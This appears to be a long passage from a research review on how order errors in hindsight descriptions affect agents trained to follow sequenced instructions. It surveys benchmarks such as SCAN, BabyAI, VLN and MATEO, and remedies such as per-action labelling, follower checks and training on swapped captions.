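Small error rates add up over many steps. If a teacher has a 5% chance of misordering each pair of neighbouring steps, and the errors are independent, a five-step description is entirely in the right order 81% of the time. For ten steps the figure is 63%, and for twenty it is 38%.

Real errors are probably not independent. A teacher whose memory drifts towards the usual order may move one step past several others, and some executions are harder to follow than others. If errors cluster, more descriptions will be fully right at the same average error rate, but the wrong ones will contain more errors.

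The convergence guarantee also weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a task consists of nine pairs of buttons, and the teacher independently reverses each pair with 5% probability. The pairs' smallest singular values multiply, so σ_min is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the ceiling on the error is 2.6 times as high as with a perfect teacher. At a 10% reversal rate, it is 7.5 times as high. For a single pair, these rates would raise the ceiling by factors of only 1.11 and 1.25.

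A long description with one order error is still mostly correct. If a teacher swaps two neighbouring steps out of ten, 44 of the 45 pairs are in the right order. An agent that learned what "then" means for each pair separately could benefit from those 44. But the ADEL update attaches the whole description to every action in the execution, without marking which pair is wrong.

### When the teacher's words are the standard

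In the setting that Misra and colleagues call learning from hindsight instruction, the teacher's own probabilities decide how well an agent does. If it answers a request d in a situation s with an execution e, its score is P_T(d | e, s), which it never sees. Its regret is the total difference between the best score available and the score it got:

Reg(T) = Σ [max P_T(d | e, s) − P_T(d | eₜ, s)],

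where the sum runs over T rounds, eₜ is the agent's execution in round t, and the maximum is over all possible executions.

When asked to press blue first, the two-button robot scores 1 − ε if it does so and ε if it presses red first. Pressing blue first is therefore best if ε is below one half. If ε is above one half, pressing red first scores higher, so an agent with no regret presses the wrong button first.

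Regret also becomes a worse measure of order errors as the teacher gets less reliable. Each wrong order adds |1 − 2ε| to the regret. If the robot presses the wrong button first in 500 out of 1,000 requests, its regret is 400 when the teacher reverses 10% of descriptions, but only 50 when the teacher reverses 45%.

One clear advantage of this standard over ADEL is that it doesn't depend on how common each order is. Suppose the robot presses red first in 90% of executions and the teacher reverses the order in 10% of descriptions. For a request to press blue first, ADEL gives the two orders even odds, while the hidden score is 0.9 for blue first and 0.1 for red first. The right order also scores higher when the teacher misreports 40% of unusual executions, by 1 to 0.4 for the usual request and by 0.6 to 0 for the unusual one. Misra and colleagues considered scoring a response by its probability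 given the request, which is closer to what ADEL learns, but rejected this because it requires an assumption about how common each response is.

An agent still has to learn the teacher's probabilities, which can be hard when there are many possible responses. Five steps can occur in 120 orders, and ten steps in about 3.6 million. The paper proves that for any algorithm choosing among K possible responses, some teacher makes the expected regret after T rounds grow at least in proportion to √(KT). The proof uses a teacher who chooses between two descriptions almost at random, slightly favouring one for a single response. A teacher who reverses nearly half of all descriptions is similarly uninformative.

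To avoid this problem, Misra and colleagues assume the teacher's probabilities have a simple structure. Each execution has a short list of numerical features that the agent is given in advance, and each description has a list of weights, one per feature, that the agent learns. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the probability. Their algorithm, LORIL, tries responses that look good or that it has little data about. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to √T and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

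The effect of order errors depends on the features. If the features record which buttons the robot pressed but not the order, two executions that differ only in order look identical, and no amount of training can separate them. The experiments don't test this, because their two tasks don't involve a sequence of steps. LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method on an artificial problem and 4.8% less on a task in which the agent picks an image to match an instruction.

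### Experiments with noisy labels

No published experiment appears to have added order errors to hindsight descriptions and measured the effect on the trained agent. Several have measured the effects of other kinds of error, with fairly encouraging results.

In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, a simulated agent lifted one of ten objects, and a vision-language model named the object from the last image of the episode. The agent then trained by imitation on about 10,000 of its own episodes with these labels. Only 54.7% of the labels contained the object's standard name, but training on them raised the agent's success at lifting the requested object from 7.1% to 64.4%. Training with perfect labels raised it to 97.9%, so the noisy labels reduced success by about a third.

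*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of controlled amounts of label noise on an agent that moved around a small grid and fetched objects differing in shade, size, colour and type. When the agent fetched the wrong object, a program relabelled the attempt with a description of the object the agent had picked up. To add noise, the researchers made the program swap each attribute for a wrong one with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50%, only about 6% of labels were completely right, yet the agent did about 80% as well as with perfect labels. Even with an 80% chance of error per attribute, it did better than with no relabelling.

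An agent can tolerate fewer errors in order than in colour. The agent in this experiment dealt with 300 possible objects, so the four attributes had about four values each on average. If half the labels for blue objects are "blue" and the errors are spread over several other colours, "blue" is still the most common label for them. Two steps have only one wrong order, so if half the descriptions get the order wrong, the agent can't learn the right one from them. The agent in this experiment also received a true reward whenever it fetched the requested object, which an agent trained only on descriptions never gets.

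Mismatched labels reduced the benefit of relabelling for Xu and colleagues' robots. Their vision-language model could label an attempt as having accomplished nothing, and its separate check of the new instruction could return "unsure". In one set of simulated tasks, removing any of these safeguards made relabelling less useful. This suggests that false descriptions matter in a current system, but it doesn't separate the effect of wrong order from that of wrong objects or invented actions.

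The closest test of order comes from navigation. In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) shuffled the sentences in written directions but left each sentence unchanged. For example, "Go straight behind the blue couch. Turn left when in front of brick wall" became the same two sentences in reverse order. The shuffle never kept the original order, and it changed over 85% of the training directions. The researchers applied it to the first stage of training (pretraining), the second (fine-tuning), or both, then tested two agents on normal directions in unfamiliar buildings.

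| Sentences shuffled in | HAMT success | VLN-BERT success |
|---|---|---|
| neither stage | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| pretraining | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| fine-tuning | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| both stages | 55.7% | 53.3% |

HAMT lost only about two points when the directions were shuffled in both training stages, although the two-button calculations would predict a severe loss. It started from random parameters and was almost never trained on directions of more than one sentence in the right order. Shuffling always reversed two-sentence directions, so an agent that learned order from the text should have learned it backwards.

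The likely explanation is that these agents hardly use sentence order. A building allows only certain routes, so an agent that sees the couch first and the wall later can often work out which sentence applies. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agents attend mainly to the names of objects, and that the benchmark may not require detailed understanding of language. The main measure of success also doesn't take order into account. A second measure compares the agent's whole path with the intended route, and HAMT's score on it also fell only slightly, from 67.2 to 65.2, when both stages were shuffled. But if the building leaves only one sensible route, following it doesn't show that the agent understood the order.

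A second benchmark, with longer paths and directions, gave a similar result for shuffled sentences but not for shuffled words. Shuffling the sentences in pretraining lowered HAMT's success from 51.4% to 50.4%, while shuffling all the words lowered it to 41.3%. The small losses from shuffling sentences are probably a poor guide to how misordered descriptions would affect a robot that has to press two buttons in a set order. Both orders are physically possible, so the robot can learn the right one only from the words, not from its surroundings.

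## How do agents fail when told to do steps in order?

Researchers can test whether an agent understands the wording of a request by asking for two steps whose order depends only on that wording. The best-controlled tests of this kind date from 2017 to 2020 and used small neural networks in artificial worlds. The networks learned from correct examples or from rewards, not from a teacher's descriptions, so the results show how well an agent can learn to follow an order when its training doesn't mislead it.

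### Learning "after" from correct examples

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the one sequence of actions that carries it out. A command has either one part, such as "jump around left", or two parts joined by "and" or "after". "And" means that the parts happen in the order mentioned, while "after" means that they happen in reverse order. For example, "walk left and run" means turn left, walk, run, while "walk left after run" means run, turn left, walk (*Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, 2022).

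SCAN's grammar produces 102 single-part commands and joins every pair of them once with "and" and once with "after". That makes 10,404 commands of each kind, so an agent that always carried out the parts in the order mentioned would get only about half of SCAN right. The best network that Lake and Baroni trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. They don't report separate scores for "and" and "after", but even if every error involved "after", the network would still have got about 99.6% of those commands right.

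Learning "after" didn't take many different examples. A network trained on 4% of the commands, about 840 of them, got about 93% of the others right. About 420 of its training commands used "after", and it saw each of them many times. Even if all its errors were on "after" commands, it got about 86% of those right. A teacher who describes executions mostly in chronological order, with 5% of descriptions non-chronological, would have to give 8,400 descriptions to supply 420 non-chronological ones.

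SCAN is better known for two failures that have little to do with order. Networks did badly on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, with a best score of 20.8%. They also failed almost completely on longer commands containing "jump" when the training set included it only on its own. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) attributes much of the length problem to one pattern missing from training. Commands such as "walk around left thrice" take 24 actions, so they couldn't appear in a training set limited to 22 actions per command, but about 80% of the test commands contained this pattern.

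Lake and Baroni's closest look at errors in two-part commands doesn't separate the effect of "after" from other causes either. One network learned "turn left" only as a separate command and then made 45 errors on longer commands that used it. All 45 were on two-part commands in which one part was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network failed on "jump right and turn left", which lists the actions in the order they should be done, so "after" can't have been the whole problem. It succeeded on "turn left thrice after turn left", but we can't tell from this whether it got the order right, because either order gives four left turns.

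*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reverses the task, so that a network reads the actions and writes a command, much as a describer works from a text log. For the actions "run, turn left, walk", the network can correctly write either "run and walk left" or "walk left after run", so the right connective depends on which part it has already written. Two networks that could use their previous word wrote a correct command 99.8% of the time. Without it, they were correct 61.1% and 51.2% of the time, although the same change did no harm when they followed commands. Some of these errors involved words other than "and" and "after", but the result suggests that a describer can have the events in the right order and still state the wrong order, because it has lost track of which event it mentioned first.

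### Agents in grid worlds

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that find and move objects in a small simulated maze. Requests can join tasks with "then" or "after you", as in "put a red ball next to the green box after you open the door". The agent can do tasks joined by "and" in either order, unlike in SCAN. A program called a verifier checks whether the agent's sequence of actions fulfils the request.

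Agents learned each level of difficulty by imitating a million demonstrations. Two pairs of levels differ mainly in whether a request contains a sequence of tasks.

| Kinds of task | Single tasks | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to" only | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| Going, opening, picking up and placing | 97.9% | 87.7% |

Part of the drop comes from having more tasks. A request can contain up to four, and an agent with a 97.9% chance of completing each would complete all four 92% of the time. Order errors could account for some of the remaining gap, but so could longer episodes, which give an agent more chances to get lost or run out of time. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues don't break the results down by connective.

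van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, made their own BabyAI levels with "before" and "after". If the agent finishes the later task first, the episode ends and counts as a failure. If it runs out of time, the episode counts separately as a timeout. Agents that learned from rewards succeeded on practically all requests with two objects, including a set that mixed "before" with "after", and on 98% of requests with three. As with SCAN, small networks could learn both chronological and non-chronological requests when the feedback was reliable.

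### Connectives that move a step

Kurenkov, Maksudov and Khan (2019), in *Task-Oriented Language Grounding for Language Input with Multiple Sub-Goals of Non-Linear Order*, tested whether agents could apply what they had learned about order to longer lists. The agent moves around a grid and must visit red, blue and green objects in the order the request specifies. Visiting the wrong object ends the episode. The requests use three connectives. The examples below leave out "go to the", which comes before every colour.

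| Connective | Shortened example | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| comma | blue, red, green | blue, red, green |
| "but first" | blue, red, but first green | green, blue, red |
| "but before" | blue, red, but before green | blue, green, red |

"But first" moves the last step to the front of the whole list, and "but before" swaps it with the step just before it. The researchers trained agents on requests with one to three visits and tested them on requests with four to six. Some agents trained only on plain comma-separated lists, while others also trained on requests with "but first" or "but before".

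The researchers compared two ways of combining the request with what the agent sees. Concatenation joins the numbers that represent each, while gated attention uses the request to strengthen or weaken parts of the visual information. Some agents also used prioritised replay, which repeats the experiences the agent can learn most from. With concatenation and prioritised replay, the agents trained on "but first" or "but before" succeeded on 100% of the training requests.

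None of the agents did well on longer requests. The table gives their success rates on plain lists of four to six visits, which all of them were tested on.

| Agent | Trained on commas only | Also "but first" | Also "but before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| Gated attention | 3.6% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Concatenation, prioritised replay | 6.5% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Gated attention, prioritised replay | 4.8% | 13.1% | 12.5% |

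Training on an order-changing connective helped agents with plain lists in seven of the eight comparisons. The best agent went from 11 correct lists out of 168 to 28 with "but first" and 35 with "but before". Kurenkov and colleagues conclude that exposure to these connectives helps agents learn what order means. That would fit the argument that chronological descriptions alone can't teach a connective. But the agents with an extra connective also had up to 39 training requests, compared with 21 for the others, so they may have benefited from more variety instead. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of requests.

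The low scores also have more to do with length than with the connectives. The agent that succeeded on 16.7% of long plain lists succeeded on about 18% of long requests with "but first". The agent that succeeded on 20.8% of long plain lists succeeded on about 14% of long requests with "but before". The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. If the agents had trouble only with the connectives, the differences would be much larger. The agents could remember only the last four views of the grid, so they may have lost their place in long lists.

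All training and testing used a single grid layout, so it's unclear whether the agents could follow the same requests in another one. The reward also depended on the agent's distance from its next correct target, so the agent got feedback about the right order as it moved, which an after-the-fact description does not provide.

### Language models

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that larger language models can solve SCAN from a handful of examples. The method has the model split a long command into short ones and then translate each into actions. One example in the prompt, "look opposite right thrice after walk", gives the model a hint about how SCAN uses "after". The model was also trained on a great deal of English, where the word means the same thing.

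Language models still had difficulty following longer lists of instructions in 2024. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on lists of two to six instructions, where each later instruction depends on the results of earlier ones. In one task, a user changes a password and a later command is valid only with the new one. The best models completed 92.5% of the lists of mathematics problems and 82% of those about security rules, but only 43.5% of those with questions about a text and 42.5% of those that required editing a text. Every model did worse on later instructions than on earlier ones.

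Accuracy can decline this way even if a model never loses its place. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right and every mistake spoils the later steps, it will get the fifth step right only 59% of the time. The errors are more informative than the scores. In one example, Llama 3 70B had to delete the word "the" from a passage but also deleted "film", a word that appeared only in the next instruction. It mixed the two steps together rather than reversing their order. The tested models are now far from the newest, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

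*MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) presents the most recent benchmark in this group. It uses 300 professional recipes in which each step has a description and a photograph. A model sees two steps and answers three questions: whether step A must come before step B, whether it must come after step B, and whether the two can happen in parallel. The model then answers the same questions with the steps swapped, and scores only if both sets of answers are right.

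GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 74%, but the researchers could afford to test it on only a fifth of the test set. On the full set, the best score was 69%, from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the task. Another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 68% when given a few worked examples. Without an explanation of the task, no model scored above 29%, partly because a model got no credit if it answered yes to more than one of the three questions.

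Swapping the order in which two steps were shown often changed the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave consistent answers for 69% of the pairs that had a required order. Models did worse when the later step was shown first, which made "after" the correct answer. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B reasoned step by step, its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false answers, was 0.79 for "before" but 0.42 for "after". GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 and 0.69. This pattern resembles the order-of-mention strategy, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the prompt. With plain instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.76 and 0.71.

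MATEO tests whether a model can identify the order a recipe requires, not whether it will follow a requested order. The two abilities can conflict, because a model that is very good at identifying the usual order may be more likely to follow it when told to use a different one. GPT-5.1 is also no longer one of the newest models, and Feng and colleagues found that its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was very good at ordering events in video. None of these benchmarks measures how often a current robot or software agent carries out requested steps in the wrong order.

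### Telling four failures apart

Suppose someone asks a robot to "stick the label on the box before you close it", and the robot closes the box first. At least four problems could cause this.

- The robot may have misread the connective, for example by taking "before" to mean "after".
- It may have lost track of what it had finished, and wrongly registered the label as already on the box.
- It may have followed the usual order, in which the label goes on last.
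- It may have been unable to do the step. If it couldn't peel the label off its backing, it might have moved on and closed the box.

More descriptions with clear connectives could help an agent that misreads requests, but not a robot that can't peel labels. A useful test therefore asks for the same two steps in both orders, with every connective. The five common forms make ten requests, and the pattern of errors shows which problem is likely. In the table, A is the step that the request puts first.

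| Problem | Errors in the ten requests | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the connective and follows order of mention | "B after A" and "Before B, A", in both orders (4 errors) | the same pattern appears with other steps |
| Swaps "before" and "after" | every form except "A, then B", in both orders (8 errors) | the same pattern appears with other steps |
| Follows the usual order | every form, but only when the request is for the unusual order (5 errors) | errors disappear with steps that have no usual order |
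| Loses track of finished steps | no fixed pattern | errors increase with longer lists and decrease if the agent can see a record of what it has done |
| Can't do a step | every request that includes the step (10 errors) | the agent also fails when asked for that step alone |

An agent that completes both steps but picks their order at random has a 1 in 4 chance of producing any particular pattern over two requests, and a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten. Real agents will probably show a mixture of problems, so each request needs several trials. The steps should also be harmless in either order, because a robot that refuses to switch on an empty kettle may still have understood the request.

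Testing agents on every form of instruction matters because most existing tests leave some out. SCAN, BabyAI and the levels by van der Meer and colleagues all put the connective between the two steps, so they can't show whether an agent gets "before you press blue, press red" backwards. Their tasks also have no usual order, so they can't show whether an agent would follow instructions to do steps in an unusual order.

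Van der Meer and colleagues' experiments show that an agent's inability to do a task can look like confusion about order. When they replaced one of the two objects with a type the agent had never seen, its success rate on the set of requests with both "before" and "after" fell from 100% to 12%, even though the connectives hadn't changed. The researchers also trained a version of the agent whose internal state had to reveal which object it was heading for. On the harder levels with unfamiliar objects, this version broke the order less often than the ordinary one but ran out of time more often. They saw it avoid the familiar object, apparently because it wasn't yet that object's turn, without reaching the unfamiliar one. It seems to have understood the order but not recognised its target.

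Another of their levels requires the agent to keep closer track of what it has done. For example, in "go to the blue box twice before go to the yellow key", it has to remember whether it has visited the box once or twice. The ordinary agent succeeded on 71% of such requests. It broke the rules in 8% of episodes, for instance by going to the next object too early, and ran out of time in 21%. It had no trouble with "before" in simpler requests, so misreading that word is unlikely to explain the failures.

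Knowing what the agent is aiming for can help to interpret an error like this. If the agent heads for the key from the start, it has probably misread the order. If it visits the box once and then heads for the key, it has more likely lost count or misunderstood "twice". A log of attempted steps is also useful. A robot that tries a jammed drawer, picks up a cup instead and then gets the drawer open has attempted the steps in the right order but completed them in reverse.

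An agent may also be sensitive to the position of instructions even when their order makes no difference to the task. Chen and colleagues asked three small language models to write a passage that met six conditions, such as a word limit and a banned word, and tried all 720 orders of the conditions. How well the models met a condition depended on its position in the list, and the best position varied between models and types of condition. A change in success when someone reorders a request therefore doesn't prove that the agent has misunderstood anything about time.

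### Checks that can't detect the wrong order

An order-blind check looks only at the final state. Let A(s) be the state that results from doing step A in state s, and define B(s) in the same way. Such a check can detect that an agent did A and B in the wrong order only if

B(A(s)) ≠ A(B(s)).

In word editing, the order of steps can change the result. If you replace every n in "now" with c and then every c with t, you get "cow" and then "tow". In the opposite order, the first replacement changes nothing and the second gives "cow". A program that compares the final word with the correct answer will catch the mistake.

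A room ends up the same whether someone closes the window or switches off the lamp first, so a check of the final state will pass either order. This is fine if the person giving the instruction doesn't care about the order, but sometimes the order matters even though the final state doesn't show it. Suppose someone tells a software agent to get a manager's approval and then send an email. If the agent sends the email first and gets approval later, a check at the end will still pass, because there is an approval and a sent email.

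Nguyen and colleagues judged success in their 2021 navigation experiments only by the agent's final location. Suppose an agent is told to pass the sofa, then the piano, and stop at the bedroom door. If it passes the piano first but still reaches the door, the run counts as a success. If the wrong order takes it to another room, the run counts as a failure, but it is scored the same as a failure to recognise the bedroom. The success rate therefore can't show whether the agent had learned from route descriptions that reversed the landmarks.

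Checking the whole execution avoids this problem. The BabyAI verifier examines the sequence of actions, and both Kurenkov's and van der Meer's agents failed as soon as they visited an object too early. Chen and colleagues instead made each instruction depend on earlier ones, so that the final answer would usually show whether the model had followed them all. This is convenient but limits what the test can show about order. If a mathematics problem needs the answer to the previous one, a model can't really solve the two in reverse order, so a correct answer doesn't show that it would choose the right order if either were possible.

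A check can also be too strict. In BabyAI, "press red and blue" allows either order, but a program that used SCAN's definition of "and" would count pressing blue first as an error. An agent trained on this feedback would learn to treat "and" as "and then". Anyone testing an agent on ordered requests has to decide which orders each request allows before counting mistakes.

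## How can order errors be prevented, detected or repaired?

One remedy is to label each action separately, because a teacher can't misorder two steps in a label that names only one. If the teacher has already described a whole execution, a program can work out the order given in the text, or test whether following the text reproduces the execution. Developers can also train the describing model to be sensitive to order, or give the agent its instructions in a formal language that makes the order unambiguous. Researchers have tested parts of all these methods, mostly for other purposes, but none of their experiments measured whether a remedy reduces the order errors of an agent trained on descriptions.

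### Labelling one action at a time

*Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) collected labels for robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table. Ten people operated four robots by remote control in episodes of about ten minutes. Crowd workers watched each video and were asked to find 24 separate actions, mark the frames where each one started and ended, and describe it as a command, such as "push the red star to the top center of the board". The robots learned from these human demonstrations, but the same labelling would work for the robots' own attempts.

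An earlier method cut random windows out of a video and asked for a description of each. A random window may contain several actions, or none worth describing. Lynch and colleagues compared this method with having annotators mark the actions themselves. In the part of their data they used for the comparison, 16% of the labels for random windows were compound instructions, compared with under 1% of the labels for marked actions. A label that describes a single action can't contain an order error, so marking the actions removes nearly every opportunity for a reversal within a label. The researchers chose to have annotators mark actions because this produced labels like the commands that people later gave the robot, and they didn't measure order errors.

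The order of the separate actions comes from their timestamps. Annotators can still mark the wrong frames, but an error of a second or two changes the order only if the actions overlap or happen close together. The captions Meng and colleagues audited also have start and end times, which may partly explain why the audit found no reversals.

This kind of labelling takes a lot of work. Sixty-four annotators produced about 299,000 labelled segments, averaging 5.8 seconds each, which covered only 18% of the recorded time. Labelling limited the amount of training data more than operating the robots did. Not all later datasets use this method. DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations that *RoboReason* (Anupam, Lal and colleagues, 2026) draws on, has timestamped frames, but its descriptions apply to whole tasks.

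Single-action labels contain almost no sentences with "before", "after" or "then". The robots that Lynch and colleagues trained can do long tasks, such as arranging blocks into a smiley face, because a person watches and sets the order by giving one short command at a time. A robot that has to follow "stick the label on the box before you close it" without a person guiding it must have learned what "before" means from other data.

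### Making sentences from timestamps

A program can write the missing sentences from timestamps. If these show that a robot pressed red and then blue, the program can use all five common ways of saying so equally often, including "Before it pressed blue, it pressed red", a form that teachers probably seldom use. A learner that relied on order of mention would then be wrong far more often than with a teacher who nearly always keeps to chronological order. Lynch and colleagues' data contain about 18 labelled segments per episode, so the program could write about 85 sentences per episode, five for each of the 17 neighbouring pairs.

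Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023), in *Test of Time*, used this approach to make training data for models that match videos with text. They joined two captioned clips from the same video and linked the captions with "before" or "after". They made more than 95,000 examples from 7,440 videos in one dataset. However, they always put the connective between the two captions, so a model could fit every example and still reverse the order of events in "Before B, A".

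Joining segments is harder for an agent because its training example needs an unbroken series of actions, whereas Bagad and colleagues could leave out whatever happened between two clips. If a robot opened a drawer between pressing red and pressing blue, training it on "press red, then blue" would also teach it to open the drawer. The program should join only segments with nothing important between them. When labels cover just 18% of the time, it may be hard to tell which segments those are.

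The new sentences can't make up for executions that never vary, such as ones that always fill the kettle before switching it on. The program also joins only events that happened, so it can't supply examples like "stop before you hit the wall". The best evidence that extra connectives help an agent is the improvement Kurenkov and colleagues found, but that may have come from more varied requests.

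### Recovering the order that a text states

If the teacher has already written a non-chronological description, a program can put the steps into chronological order. Landhäußer and colleagues built one to process the descriptions of animations that they had collected. Suppose that a teacher writes, "It pressed blue after it pressed red. At the beginning, it opened the lid." The program first lists the actions in order of mention, between markers for the start and end:

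[start, blue, red, lid, end]

It then goes through the text sentence by sentence and turns each temporal expression into an operator, which moves one action and keeps another, the anchor, in place. The operator "before" puts the moved action directly before the anchor, and "after" puts it directly after. A third operator, "at", puts an action in a numbered position. In the first sentence here, red is the anchor, so blue moves to the place after it:

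[start, red, blue, lid, end]

In the second sentence, the start marker is the anchor, and the lid moves to the place after it:

[start, lid, red, blue, end]

Landhäußer and colleagues tested the program on 24 texts with 166 temporal expressions. It handled 142 correctly (86%), missed 17 and misread 7. It got the whole order right for 17 of the texts, and nine moves would have corrected the other seven. Many of its mistakes had no effect because expressions like "then" usually leave the order of mention unchanged. The 86% may therefore overstate how well the program handled expressions that do change the order, which the paper doesn't score separately.

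One writer accounted for 13 of the 17 missed expressions. This person often referred back to earlier actions in new words, and the program recognised a repeated action only if the wording was identical. Three of the seven misreadings came from errors in the software that analysed the grammar. A current language model would probably do better at recognising reworded actions and analysing grammar.

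The program can also impose an order that the text leaves open. Suppose the teacher writes, "It opened the lid. It pressed red. After it opened the lid, it pressed blue." The program moves the blue press directly after the lid opening, and therefore before the red press. But the teacher said only that the blue press came after the lid opening. A system that prepares training data should keep the order relations that the teacher stated and leave the rest open.

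A program that works out the order of events from a description cannot correct a false report. If a teacher saw red pressed first but says "it pressed blue, then red", a program that reads the sentence perfectly will still put blue first. Some of the texts that Landhäußer and colleagues used for testing misreported the animation they described, so the researchers based the correct order for each test on the text instead of the animation.

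The program therefore helps only with true descriptions that a learner might misread. Rewriting these in chronological order protects a learner that relies on order of mention, but it removes the examples that could have taught it what "after" means. Training on both versions would keep those examples. Another option is to rewrite people's requests too, so that the agent only has to follow a list from first to last. The program then has to interpret the connectives, and if it misreads one, the agent will do the steps in the wrong order.

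### Following the description again

Following a description and comparing the result with the original execution can reveal that the description is false. Nguyen and colleagues built such a check into the simulated teachers for their 2021 experiments. When the agent's execution differed too much from the ideal one for the human request to describe it, the teacher followed four steps.

1. A language model proposed several descriptions of the execution, up to six in navigation and eleven in word modification.
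2. A second model, the follower, carried out each description from the same starting point.
3. The teacher kept the descriptions for which the follower's execution was close enough to the agent's.
4. The agent received one of these or an empty string, chosen at random with equal probability.

The agent therefore got an empty string a third of the time when two descriptions passed, and every time when none passed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the check, so the check's benefit is unknown.

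Whether the check can catch a reversal depends partly on how it compares executions. In navigation, its score combined whether a path ended near the goal with how well the two paths matched in order. If the follower passes the piano before the sofa and the agent passed them in the opposite order, the score will usually fall. In word modification, the check compared only the output words for five different inputs. "Add x to the start, then change the last letter to d" normally gives the same words in either order, so the check would miss a reversal of these two edits.

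A reversal can also go undetected if the follower ignores the stated order, because the follower could still reproduce the agent's path from directions in the wrong order. The navigation agents that Zhu and colleagues trained largely seemed to ignore the order.

The check can also fail when the follower misunderstands the wording. Suppose the robot pressed red and then blue. A follower that carries out actions in the order they are mentioned would reject "press blue after red", which is true, and accept "press red after blue", which is false. If the describer and the follower both learned from a teacher who swaps "before" and "after", they would make the same mistake and the check would miss it. Nguyen and colleagues trained both models on human requests paired with correct executions, which makes such a shared mistake less likely.

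A follower that always keeps to the usual order would instead remove all descriptions of unusual executions from the training data, although the agent most needs these descriptions to learn what the connectives mean. If a robot switches the kettle on before filling it, the follower would fill the kettle first, whatever order the description gives. Its actions would not match the robot's, so it would reject both the true description and a false one that gives the usual order.

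A simple calculation shows how much a good follower could help. Suppose that the teacher reverses the order in a fraction ε of descriptions, and that the follower carries out the stated order with probability q and the opposite order otherwise. If their errors are independent, the share of false descriptions among those that pass is

ε(1 − q) / [ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q].

For a teacher who reverses 10% of descriptions, the results are as follows.

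| Follower obeys the stated order (q) | Descriptions kept | False among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 66% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

The check is therefore most useful when a reliable follower already exists. An agent at the start of training can't check its own descriptions because it doesn't yet understand them. The check is also much more practical in simulation, because on a physical robot everything has to be returned to its starting position and the task done again.

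### Training models to notice a reversed caption

A check that takes less work is to use a model to test whether a description matches the recording better than the same description with its steps swapped. Bagad and colleagues tested seven existing models that turn a video and a text into lists of numbers and score how well the two match. They made 180 simple videos in which two coloured shapes appear one after the other, each with a correct caption and one with the events swapped. The models scored between 42% and 52%, about the same as guessing, although six of them could usually match a video of a single event with its caption.

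These models learn by contrast, which means that training raises the score for a video's own caption and lowers it for the captions of other videos. The other captions usually mention different objects, so a model can succeed without noticing order. Bagad and colleagues therefore added the correct caption with its two events swapped to the wrong captions. In simplified form, training minimises

−log [ exp(v·t) / (Σ exp(v·t′) + exp(v·t_rev)) ],

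where v is the vector for the video, t for its true caption and t_rev for the swapped one. The sum runs over all the unswapped captions in the current batch, including the true one, and the dot stands for the matching score. The swapped caption mentions the same objects and actions as the true one, so the model has to use their order to tell the two apart.

Bagad and colleagues applied this to one existing model, VideoCLIP, using one to three hours of extra training on four graphics cards. The table shows the share of test videos for which the model scored the true caption higher than the swapped one.

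| Dataset | No extra training | Joined captions only | Joined and swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | 48.1% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
| ActivityNet | 49.6% | 59.7% | 85.7% |
| Charades | 47.1% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Charades-Ego | 53.7% | 60.1% | 68.2% |

Swapped captions helped on every dataset, though on Charades most of the improvement came from captions joined with "before" and "after". The researchers attribute the low score on TEMPO to the short gaps between clips, typically 6.4 seconds compared with 58.8 in ActivityNet. When they shortened the gaps in Charades-Ego, ordering became harder. Gaps can't be the whole explanation, because Charades-Ego had the longest gaps and still scored well below ActivityNet. But neighbouring steps in a robot's task are usually only seconds apart, so the TEMPO result may be the better guide for robots.

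The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The trained models did well with "First A, then B", a form they hadn't seen in this training. On a separate set of two-choice questions with "before" and "after", they scored between 50.3% and 58.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Early tests with another model, which used only four frames per video, were less promising.

Fujiwara, Tanaka and Yu (2024), in *Chronologically Accurate Retrieval for Temporal Grounding of Motion-Language Models*, used a similar method for recordings of human movement. They used a language model, GPT-3.5, to split each caption into separate events, then shuffled the events to make false captions. They tested whether models that match captions to movements chose the true caption over the false one for 2,677 movements with more than one event. Models trained without shuffled captions were right 63% to 67%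 of the time. Models trained with them were right 91% to 93% of the time when both captions were lists of events, and about 99% or more when the true caption was the original human sentence. The second comparison is easier, perhaps because a model can distinguish a person's sentence from a list made by GPT-3.5.

The false captions also contained clues unrelated to movement. A caption usually introduces "a person" and then says "he" or "she", so a shuffled caption may begin with a pronoun. When Fujiwara and colleagues replaced these words with "the person" and standardised the articles, their best model fell from 94.6% to 81.2%. It had learned a good deal about the order of events, but had also partly learned to recognise disordered English. A teacher's false description wouldn't contain this clue, because someone who gets the order wrong still writes "the robot opened the drawer, then it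 lifted the cup", with the pronoun in the right place.

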